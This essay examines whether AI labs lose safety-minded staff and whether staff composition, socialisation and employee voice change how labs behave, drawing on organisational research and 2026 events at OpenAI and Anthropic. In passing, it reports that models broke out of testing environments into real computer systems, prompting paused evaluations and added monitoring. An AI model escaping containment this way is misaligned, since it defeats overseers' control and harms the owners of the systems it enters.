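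Where people go is some evidence of their motives. Benton can't have joined METR for shares, because it is a nonprofit. But a DeepMind researcher who goes to Anthropic might have wanted its shares, its computing power or its approach to safety, and the destination alone doesn't show which.

Anthropic's listing offers a way to separate these motives. Until November 2026, recruits could hope for a large gain when the company went public. That attraction is now gone, while OpenAI had still not listed at that point. If researchers leaving DeepMind start to prefer OpenAI, the hope of such a gain probably explained a good part of Anthropic's success in recruiting them. If they keep choosing Anthropic as often as before, its reputation for safety or the quality of its research becomes a better explanation.

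### Leaving the industry or moving to Anthropic

Safety-minded people could leave one lab for another without becoming rarer in the industry. Suppose two labs have 1,000 staff each, and 200 people at each are safety-minded. If 100 of them move from the first lab to the second, the safety-minded share falls to 11% at the first and rises to 27% at the second, while the share across both labs stays at 20%. If the same 100 people go to nonprofits instead, the second lab stays at 20% and the share across both drops to 16%. The first lab's share falls to 11% in both cases, so its departure numbers alone can't show whether safety-minded people are leaving the industry.

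Staff moving between labs have disproportionately gone to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded after concluding that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Fortune (2024) called Anthropic the main beneficiary when people leave other labs over safety. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. These ratios cover engineers in general, many of whom may have moved for Anthropic shares or because they admired its coding models. The ratios would also be high if Anthropic had more vacancies for its size.

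At least 60% of DeepMind's recent leavers went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so at most 40% left the frontier labs. That 40% includes people who joined Microsoft or founded startups such as Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5.1 billion. Only a minority of leavers can have gone to universities, governments and nonprofits.

High pay across the industry would produce this pattern because, as in Priya's case, changing labs costs far less than leaving the industry. The filtering claim may therefore be roughly right about OpenAI in 2024 but wrong about the industry, because some of the people OpenAI lost were working at Anthropic a few months later.

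People have also joined Anthropic from outside the labs, as Carlsmith did after about seven years at Open Philanthropy. Counting only resignations misses arrivals like his, each of which offsets one departure like Benton's.

There is a little evidence about who stays at Anthropic. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If the most worried employees were steadily leaving, one would expect the longest-serving staff to be the calmest. Senior people aren't always the longest-serving, and they may be more worried because they know more about the latest models. His remark also fits a company whose early staff joined for its mission and whose newer staff joined for other reasons. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic has already lost most of the people who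 worry about the dangers of AI.

Safety-minded staff can gather at one lab only while they trust it. Coxon moved from OpenAI to the company with the best reputation for safety and left after four months, having decided that the AI race itself was the problem. Someone who reaches that conclusion has no better frontier lab to move to, so they must either stay or give up most of their income.

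## Does a change in who works at a lab change how it behaves?

The last step in the filtering argument is that a lab with fewer safety-minded staff will take more risks. But a lab's behavior may not reflect the average views of the people it hires, because employees can change their minds after they join, managers can overrule them, and a few people who are hard to replace may have more influence than everyone else combined.

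### Why colleagues resemble each other

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider (not the Schneider behind the Zurich experiments) argued that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". His theory, which Jackson and Chung (2008) discuss in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, has three steps. People apply to organisations where they expect to fit in (attraction), organisations hire people who resemble their current staff (selection), and people leave if they turn out not to fit (attrition). As this repeats, the staff become more alike.

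Under the theory psychologists call *attraction-selection-attrition*, a lab whose founders feared AI should attract worried applicants, prefer them at interview and keep them longer. A lab whose founders wanted to move fast should do the same with less worried people. Labs would become less alike, but not every lab would become less cautious, and the industry as a whole might not change. The theory doesn't depend on high pay.

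There is fairly good evidence that people who work together have similar personalities. Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that personalities differed between organisations, even within the same industry. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (2005) reports similar results for 32 organisations.

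The evidence about how colleagues come to be alike is much weaker. In *Do People Make the Place?*, people who chose differently between job offers from two organisations differed in their need to achieve, but not in any other need measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* examined the last step, when people leave, and found no sign that it made the remaining staff more alike. Colleagues could also be alike because they have the same occupation. Jackson and Chung point out that personality is related to choice of occupation, so a lab full of machine-learning researchers might look uniform even if it hired them at random.

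All of these studies measured what staff are like, and none of them measured whether the organisation acted differently as a result.

### Hiring matters more than quitting in a fast-growing lab

Harrison and Carroll (2021) use computer simulations in *Culture and Demography in Organizations* to study how hiring, socialisation and staff turnover change a company's culture. They find that hiring and turnover play a central role, and that studying socialisation alone misses some surprising effects.

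Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 40% are safety-minded (the shares are invented). In one year, 20% of the safety-minded staff and 10% of the others quit, leaving 320 safety-minded people and 540 others. If the lab grows by 152% that year, the rate Zeki estimated for Anthropic's technical staff, it ends the year with 2,520 people, so it has to hire 1,660. If 40% of those hires are safety-minded, the lab ends up with 984 safety-minded staff, or 39% of the total. If only 20% are, it ends up with 652, or 26%.

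The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. The others quit at 10% in every row.

| Growth in the year | Safety-minded share of hires | Safety-minded staff who quit | Safety-minded share at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152% | 40% | 20% | 39% |
| 152% | 40% | 50% | 36% |
| 152% | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| 152% | 20% | 10% | 27% |
| None | 40% | 20% | 38% |
| None | 20% | 20% | 35% |

Even if half of the safety-minded staff quit, which is about what Kokotajlo estimated for OpenAI's AGI safety staff in 2024, their share of the staff drops by only four percentage points as long as the lab hires the same kind of people as before. If it hires half as many safety-minded people, their share falls by 13 points or more. Persuading them to stay as long as everyone else would recover only about one of those points.

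Quitting becomes more important when growth slows. If the rates stay the same for many years, the mix settles at the point where

safety-minded ÷ others = (h ÷ (1 − h)) × (growth + others' quit rate) ÷ (growth + safety-minded quit rate)

If 40% of new hires are safety-minded but safety-minded staff quit at a higher rate than their colleagues, their share of staff settles at about 39% in a lab that grows by 152% a year and at 34% in one that grows by 27%. In a lab that has stopped growing, it settles at 25%, though it takes a decade to fall to 28%. The higher quit rate would therefore reduce the safety-minded share mostly after rapid growth ends.

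This calculation assumes that nobody changes their mind. If 15% of the 984 safety-minded people in the first row stopped worrying during the year, the share would fall from 39% to 33%. That drop is several times the effect of the difference in quit rates.

Harrison and Carroll's model includes this kind of change, as well as what they call alienation, in which people who don't fit in choose to leave, perhaps because colleagues ignore them or managers give them unpleasant work. In their simulations of mergers, selective hiring, socialisation by management and alienation had the strongest influence on whether two cultures blended. Carroll told LaPlante (2006) that managers should be cautious about the alienation finding because it comes from a theoretical model with specific assumptions.

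After the year in the example, two thirds of the staff are new and will learn the lab's habits largely from one another. New staff can also change existing staff. Columbia Business School describes a company that began choosing new employees for how well they fitted its culture. This had no clear effect on existing staff's performance across the whole company, but in offices where the new employees made up 20% to 40% of the staff, existing staff began to perform significantly better. The researchers measured performance, not values, so the result is only a hint that a lab's existing staff might change once enough newcomers arrive.

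### From the mix of staff to a decision

The effect of a fall in the safety-minded share of staff from 40% to 26% depends on how the lab makes decisions. Suppose it picks five employees at random to review each new model. The chance that at least one of them is safety-minded falls from 92% to 78%, and the chance that at least three of them are safety-minded falls from 32% to 11%. The lab will therefore behave much as it did before if a single objection is enough to delay a release, but cautious decisions will become much rarer if a delay needs a majority.

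Managers choose reviewers deliberately, so their values may matter more than the average values across the company. With 652 safety-minded people on staff, managers can easily find cautious reviewers if they want them, or fill every panel with other people.

### The same people can behave differently at work

An employer can also change how people behave without changing who they are. The best-known test of this is an experiment in a 2014 paper by Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who averaged 11.5 years in banking. Half of them, chosen at random, answered seven questions about their jobs, and the others answered seven about unrelated things, such as how much television they watched.

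Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online, knowing beforehand which side would win them about $20 on each toss. To imitate the competition in banking, the researchers paid people only if their total at least matched that of a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial. Nobody could tell whether any individual had lied, but an honest group should win about half its tosses.

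The bankers who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6% of the time, which is consistent with honesty. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2%. The researchers estimate that about 26% of the second group cheated. When they repeated the experiment with 133 people from other industries, questions about work made no significant difference. Questions about banking also had no significant effect on 222 students, which suggests that thinking about money wasn't enough to cause the cheating.

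The bankers were assigned questions at random, so sorting can't explain why those prompted to think about their job behaved worse. Gill and colleagues found in Frankfurt that less trustworthy students were more likely to go into finance, so both sorting and the job itself may affect behavior in the industry. But the coin-tossing effect is small, at less than one extra winning toss per person, and it comes from one bank.

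In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo ran the same task with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. They found some dishonesty, but no significant increase among bankers who had been thinking about work. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the bankers were also no more dishonest when they kept the winnings than when the winnings went to charity.

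The two teams partly agree about why their results differ. Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two, both commercial banks, took part. Many of the others worried about what the study might find. Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably the least willing to participate, as Ritter (2019) reported in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*. The bank in their experiment had been involved in several prominent legal disputes. They added that they never meant to imply that all banks have a bad culture.

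The bank experiments suggest that some workplaces can make people behave worse, but that others in the same industry may not. A similar test would be inexpensive to run at AI labs, though the labs most willing to allow it would probably be those most confident of the result. Researchers could ask half of a lab's staff about their jobs and the other half about television, then ask everyone how dangerous they think the next model is.

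#### Years of working together

Socialisation at a lab would take years, much longer than a coin-tossing task that lasts a few minutes. In *Selection or Socialization?*, Hudson (2025) tried to separate sorting from socialisation over a longer period. The study used the political donations and job histories of executives at 823 American companies from 2000 to 2022. Chief executives with strong political views were no more likely than others to appoint people who shared their views. But the donations of executives who worked under them gradually became more like their boss's, a shift that was detectable only after several years.

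Donations are public, so some executives may have changed their giving without changing their beliefs. This may not matter much for a lab's behaviour, because a researcher who still fears the next model but no longer says so in meetings has the same effect on the release date as one who has stopped worrying.

Attrition also matters in some leadership groups. *Directors who disagree politically with an incoming CEO*, from the Mendoza College of Business, describes research in which board members were more likely to leave if their politics differed from the new chief executive's.

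The two processes can also be hard to tell apart because one leads to the other. *Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 10.24 million emails that 601 employees of an American technology company sent over five years. It measured how closely each person's language matched their colleagues'. Newcomers who were slow to adapt in their first six months were more likely to lose their jobs. People who had adapted well but later drifted away from their colleagues' language were more likely to quit.

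If something similar happens at AI labs, a resignation may be the last stage of a change that began years earlier. Labs would also remove some misfits before they can leave in protest, so a lab with few resignations over safety might have few objectors left, or might never have had many.

### Shared denial

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou models how a whole organisation can ignore a danger that its members have good reason to notice. The people in his model feel pleasure or dread when they think about their future. Bad news adds to their dread, so they are tempted to disregard it, even though they will then make worse decisions.

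Colleagues can make the temptation to dismiss bad news stronger or weaker. Suppose Farah, who has $10 million in lab shares, sees a worrying test result. If her colleagues would respond by delaying the model, she can accept the result fairly calmly, since the delay will protect her. If they would release the model anyway, accepting the result means facing a disaster she can't prevent, so she has more reason to tell herself the test was flawed. Her colleagues are in the same position, so each person's denial makes denial more attractive to the others. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion".

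This holds only if colleagues' mistakes are harmful. If Farah's colleagues were too optimistic about a dull but harmless project, their extra effort would benefit her, and she would find the truth easier to accept.

The same group of people can therefore end up realistic or deluded, depending on what each expects of the others. A lab could change from one state to the other with no change in its staff. In the model, leaders' denial tends to spread downwards because their decisions affect everyone below them. Bénabou also explains why a group might agree in advance to protect people who bring bad news, knowing that everyone will later want to silence them.

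High pay in shares could make denial more tempting, since people with a large stake have more to lose from bad news. But Anthropic doesn't obviously fit this theory. Nolan reported that Hubinger, in backing Coxon, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and isn't clearly on track to get one. People in denial about the danger don't usually write that in public. Any shared denial at Anthropic is more likely to be about whether the company can win the race and still be careful.

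### Complaining instead of leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by trying to change it, which he called voice. He worried that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the critics who would have fought hardest to improve it. This is close to the claim that AI labs filter out safety-minded staff over time.

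High pay may keep people who are worried about safety in their jobs, where they can complain. Complaints are also more effective when the employer believes that the critics might leave. A researcher with offers from three other labs can threaten to leave more easily than someone with a mortgage and no other offers.

Suppose a lab would lose $50 million if a star researcher left and $1 million if an ordinary engineer did. If a planned policy gives each of 20 stars a 50% chance of leaving, its expected cost is $500 million. It would take 1,000 ordinary engineers, each with the same chance of leaving, to put as much pressure on the lab. How cautious the lab is could therefore depend more on whether it keeps 20 safety-minded stars than on whether it keeps most of its safety-minded engineers.

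Scarcity gives the same power to star researchers who want their lab to move faster. Some people left DeepMind because they were frustrated that it was behind, and a lab that fears losing such people has a reason to speed up. So whether high pay makes labs safer through staff voice depends on what the most sought-after researchers want.

The threat to leave also has to be believable. Someone with $20 million in unvested shares will find it hard to convince her managers that she would leave for a nonprofit. She could threaten to join a rival that would replace her shares, but if that rival is racing just as fast, her managers may doubt that she would move over safety. Speaking up is therefore most effective on matters where labs differ, such as whether to support a particular law, and least effective against the race itself.

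Hirschman noticed that people may also stay because leaving would not spare them the harm they object to. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, and so may prefer to stay and argue. AI researchers who expect a catastrophe are in the same position, because leaving a lab does not protect them from its models.

Staff who stay to argue don't always change what their organization does. Hirschman described how officials in President Johnson's government who doubted its Vietnam War policy became accepted dissenters. Their colleagues let them speak, but knew in advance what they would say and discounted it. The dissenters felt they had done their duty, and the war continued. A lab's safety team could end up in a similar role.

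#### Who stays when they disagree

Disagreement doesn't always make people leave. In the LSE Business Review, Y Sekou Bermiss describes a study of about 40,000 investment professionals in American private equity over ten years. Conservatives at mostly liberal firms were more likely than average to leave, but liberals at mostly conservative firms were less likely to.

In interviews, both groups said they felt marginalised. Bermiss suggests that some who stayed were trying to change their firms gradually, and that others saw their colleagues as potential converts. One vice president said there was "no better place to proselytise than in a place full of nonbelievers". A safety-minded researcher might choose a reckless lab over a careful one for that reason, as Maya would.

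In the same interviews, one conservative said that he and a like-minded colleague "hardly ever" gave their opinions at work, which explains why outsiders may not hear from such people. Many people who stay don't use their chance to speak up.

### What staff pressure changed in 2026

The clearest signs of employees influencing AI labs by speaking up concern politics. OpenAI used to resist regulation but then began working more closely with lawmakers in several states. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped bring about the change.

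An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company debates a lot internally but ultimately bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Sources close to the companies instead told Curi that, as the public turned against AI and safety incidents drew attention, executives decided some regulation was inevitable and tried to shape it in their favour.

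All three explanations predict the same change at about the same time. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems. This gave staff a reason to protest, executives a reason to reconsider, and politicians a reason to act. The best test of staff influence would be whether a lab adopted a policy that only its staff wanted.

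OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. This is closer to a test of staff influence, because public pressure on a company to support a bill doesn't necessarily extend to an executive's political gifts, which makes staff criticism a more plausible cause here. Still, the political climate had made such donations riskier for anyone in the industry.

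People outside OpenAI also believe that its researchers have influence. An investor in the company told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers, which is the mechanism in the example of the 20 stars. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy, but a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

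#### Donations by employees

High pay also lets staff oppose their managers through political donations. Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, supported the right of states to pass AI safety laws, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted him to lose his June primary. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that the biggest donors among OpenAI's employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups that backed him. Anthropic's employees gave in line with their own executives.

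The pattern among OpenAI donors is the opposite of what Hudson found among executives, whose donations drifted towards their boss's. This suggests that working at OpenAI hasn't led these donors to adopt the leadership's politics. At Anthropic, the agreement between staff and executives could come from sorting, socialisation, or executives taking their position partly because their staff held it.

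#### Petitions and the pace of development

Changing a company's position on a bill is easier than changing how fast it builds. The July petition *Pacing the Frontier* was about speed, and by September more than 1,300 lab employees had signed it, according to Nolan. But the petition asked the government to act, and Anthropic's chief executive also signed it, so it was hardly a staff protest against management there.

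Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the break-ins, partly in response to concerns like those in the letter. PBS describes a narrower pause, in which both companies stopped some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. The break-ins alone are enough to explain either kind of pause, and the race continued. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released.

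#### Anthropic and the limits of concern

After Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year, its researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal. Their resistance shows that staff can hinder an agreement their managers want. But as the surveys of AI workers found, people may object to military uses for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe, so a lab's staff could resist weapons work without worrying about the dangers of its next model.

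Leaving freed Coxon to speak out, and the post announcing his resignation had more than 115 million views within days, according to Mills. Colleagues who stayed then supported him in public. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, although researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

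If Marks is right, Anthropic is a strong counterexample to the idea that worried staff make a lab slow down. It has many people who fear AI, some of them in senior jobs, and it is developing more powerful models about as fast as its rivals. Such staff may still make it more careful in other ways, such as how it tests models or which laws it supports, and it might be moving even faster without them. But its employees' values haven't stopped it from competing, and a lab whose staff worried less would face the same competition.

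OpenAI's October firings may have discouraged other staff from speaking up, but the most sought-after researchers have less to fear than people the company could replace in a month.

### How typical are the people who speak up?

Nobody knows whether the staff who speak out resemble their colleagues. VandeHei and Allen wrote that Axios reporters had talked to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, and that they sounded increasingly frightened. This is useful evidence that some people at the companies are seriously afraid. But these people chose to talk to reporters, and they are a tiny part of a combined staff of more than 9,000.

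The petition reached many more people, but its 1,300 signatures would be only about 14% of the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic even if every signer worked there. People at other labs also signed, so the true share was lower. We can't infer much from this about how many agreed. If 60% of a lab's staff support a petition and one in five supporters signs, 12% of the staff will have signed. The same share will have signed if only 15% support it and four in five of them sign.

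It is also hard to tell what staff think when they say nothing. Worried staff at OpenAI might keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. At Anthropic, where the chief executive and several team leaders talk openly about catastrophe, the people who keep quiet may be those who think the danger is exaggerated.

Compared with the wider field, the vocal staff seem less unusual than they sound. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% isn't far from that. But Hubinger expects the danger within a decade, which makes it far more urgent, and the survey covered researchers in general, not people who had accepted jobs at a lab.

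The number of people who speak up can also rise while safety-minded staff become a smaller share of the workforce. If 5% of a lab's 1,000 employees are willing to criticise it in public, it has 50 critics. If the lab grows to 2,520 employees and the share falls to 3%, it has about 76. Newspapers would report more dissent even though the average employee had become less likely to dissent.
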